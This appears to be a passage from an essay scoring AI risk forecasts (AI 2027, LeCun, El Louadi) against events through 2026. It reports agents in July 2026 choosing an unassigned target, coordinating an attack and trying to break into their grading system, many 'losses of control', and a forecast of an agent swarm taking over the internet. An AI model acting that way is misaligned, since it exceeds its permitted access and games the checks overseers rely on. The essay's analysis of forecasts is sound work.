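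Early in 2026 they compared the story's 2025 with the real one. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the forecast speed. Some of the results were:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of repairing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
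| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast was furthest off on software repair. The best score was 72 percent when the forecast was written, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The top company's small lead also supports Sacks's point that no single laboratory was pulling ahead of the others.

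The authors graded their own predictions, and the total depends on how they combine the individual scores. A plain average gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. They preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. They judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on schedule, but judgment leaves more room for generosity than measurement does. A commenter on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* says that nobody can grade a statement such as "the model was aligned" (it has the goals its makers intended) until something goes seriously wrong.

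At 65 percent of the forecast speed, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The revised forecast, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, is between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nobody can score the deadly ending yet.

### Predictions by sceptics

In January 2022 Yann LeCun argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that a system that learns from text would never understand the physical world. His example was that when you push a table, the things on it move too. He believed that no text explains this, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. By the spring of 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun was wrong about his example, though he may still be right that these systems understand the physical world poorly.

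*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is a second sceptical forecast, published by a blogger who found *AI 2027* implausible. It predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens", beyond the hype of 2025, and that AI is still not meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks doubtful after July 2026, although people will disagree about what counts as scary. The second could easily come true.

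Enthusiasts have failed as well. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also marks as false a forecast, made with 60 percent confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar problems that year. (A 60 percent forecast fails four times in ten even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.)

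Here are the main claims together:

| Claim | Due | What would count as failure | Did anyone act? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people produce spam and fake news (OpenAI, 2019) | No date | Little misuse after full release | Yes, a nine-month delay | Wrong about GPT-2, right about later models |
| Training beyond GPT-4 risks loss of control (pause letter, 2023) | No date | Not stated | No pause | No score possible |
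| False information, helped by AI, could badly disrupt several elections (World Economic Forum, 2024) | January 2026 | At most one such election | Partly | Mostly wrong |
| AI might enable many more people to make biological attacks (Amodei, 2023) | July 2025 to July 2026 | AI gives novices little practical help | Yes, but the trial removed the filters | Unsupported for mid-2025 models, open for later ones |
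| AI with a goal will break into other machines (Omohundro, 2008) | No date | Capable agents stay within their limits | Too little | Right about break-ins |
| AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may kill almost everyone (*AI 2027*, 2025) | 2027 and 2030 | Progress stalls or is far slower | Not relevant to its speed | 65% of forecast speed in 2025, disaster not yet due |
| AI that learns from text will never know that objects move with a table (LeCun, 2022) | Never | A chatbot answers correctly | Not relevant | Wrong |
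| Nothing particularly scary happens (*My AI Predictions for 2027*) | December 2027 | A serious incident that isn't hype | Not relevant | Not yet due, looks doubtful |

The warnings about GPT-2, elections and pathogens all concerned people misusing AI, and all three overestimated the near-term harm. The warning that did best was about what AI systems would do without being asked. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to judge the two kinds of warning separately.

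### The claim that nothing had been observed

The most thorough argument from AI's record against the fear of extinction is El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, from the end of 2025. El Louadi says the fear requires AI to keep improving itself, to have its own strategic awareness, and to have lethal goals that nobody can correct. According to El Louadi, nobody had observed any of these.

El Louadi argues that experiments in AI self-improvement produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and that people designed every major advance since 2023. Progress was also getting more expensive. Yearly spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The MMLU comparison is weak because the best models were already close to the maximum score and had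 little room to improve.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on two of the paper's claims. El Louadi had written that there was no autonomous agency, and that AI models were, if anything, too eager to please. In July, agents chose a target that nobody had given them, coordinated an attack on it and, according to Amodei, tried to break into the system that was grading them. People will disagree about whether this shows strategic awareness, but it is hard to describe these agents as too eager to please.

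El Louadi had also written that standard techniques were reducing catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude every year. That is difficult to reconcile with 80 losses of control at one company. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, the highest rate it had recorded. (More people were using agents and looking for trouble by then, so the rise in reports doesn't prove that each agent had become less reliable.)

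The other claims still stand. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, but people still direct that work. In September, Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) described self-improving AI as a research goal, not an inevitability. No disclosed incident killed anyone, and OpenAI was able to investigate its agents and restrict them afterwards. Nobody has shown that bad goals in an AI system are impossible to correct.

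El Louadi thinks we should be more sceptical because these phenomena haven't appeared in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper on machines that improve themselves. But for most of that time no computer could write a useful program by itself, so people who fear AI and people who don't would both have expected nothing to happen. Only the last few years provide much evidence, and El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 don't rule out faster progress later.

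### From small harms to extinction

Smaller harms can be evidence for part of the mechanism by which AI might cause extinction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone thinks extinction requires three things: agents ignore their limits (50 percent), they become able to defeat every attempt to stop them (10 percent), and they then kill everyone (10 percent). Multiplying these gives 0.5 percent. If the incidents of 2026 convince this person that the first is certain, the total doubles to 1 percent, but the other two numbers remain as uncertain as before.

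GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* also predicts that AI will cause crises, some of them deadly, but won't end civilisation, so it recommends regulating AI rather than building bunkers. This is a reasonable reading of the record so far, but if the pessimists were right, the record would look the same shortly before something worse happened.

Failed near-term alarms count against the people who raised them and the methods they used, but they are only weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Musk's forecasts deserve less trust, and so do confident estimates of how quickly criminals will exploit a new model. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", so his warning can be checked by September 2027. If agents are nowhere near able to do this by then, people should trust his next deadline less.

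None of these scores directly tests a claim about extinction. Evan Hubinger believes the risk over the next ten years is roughly 10 percent. Even if he is right, humanity will probably still be alive in 2036. As with the Cold War, surviving such a short period would hardly help us choose between his view and a firm sceptic's. If the risk stayed at 10 percent in every decade, humanity would have to survive for roughly 220 years before the evidence favoured the sceptic by ten to one.
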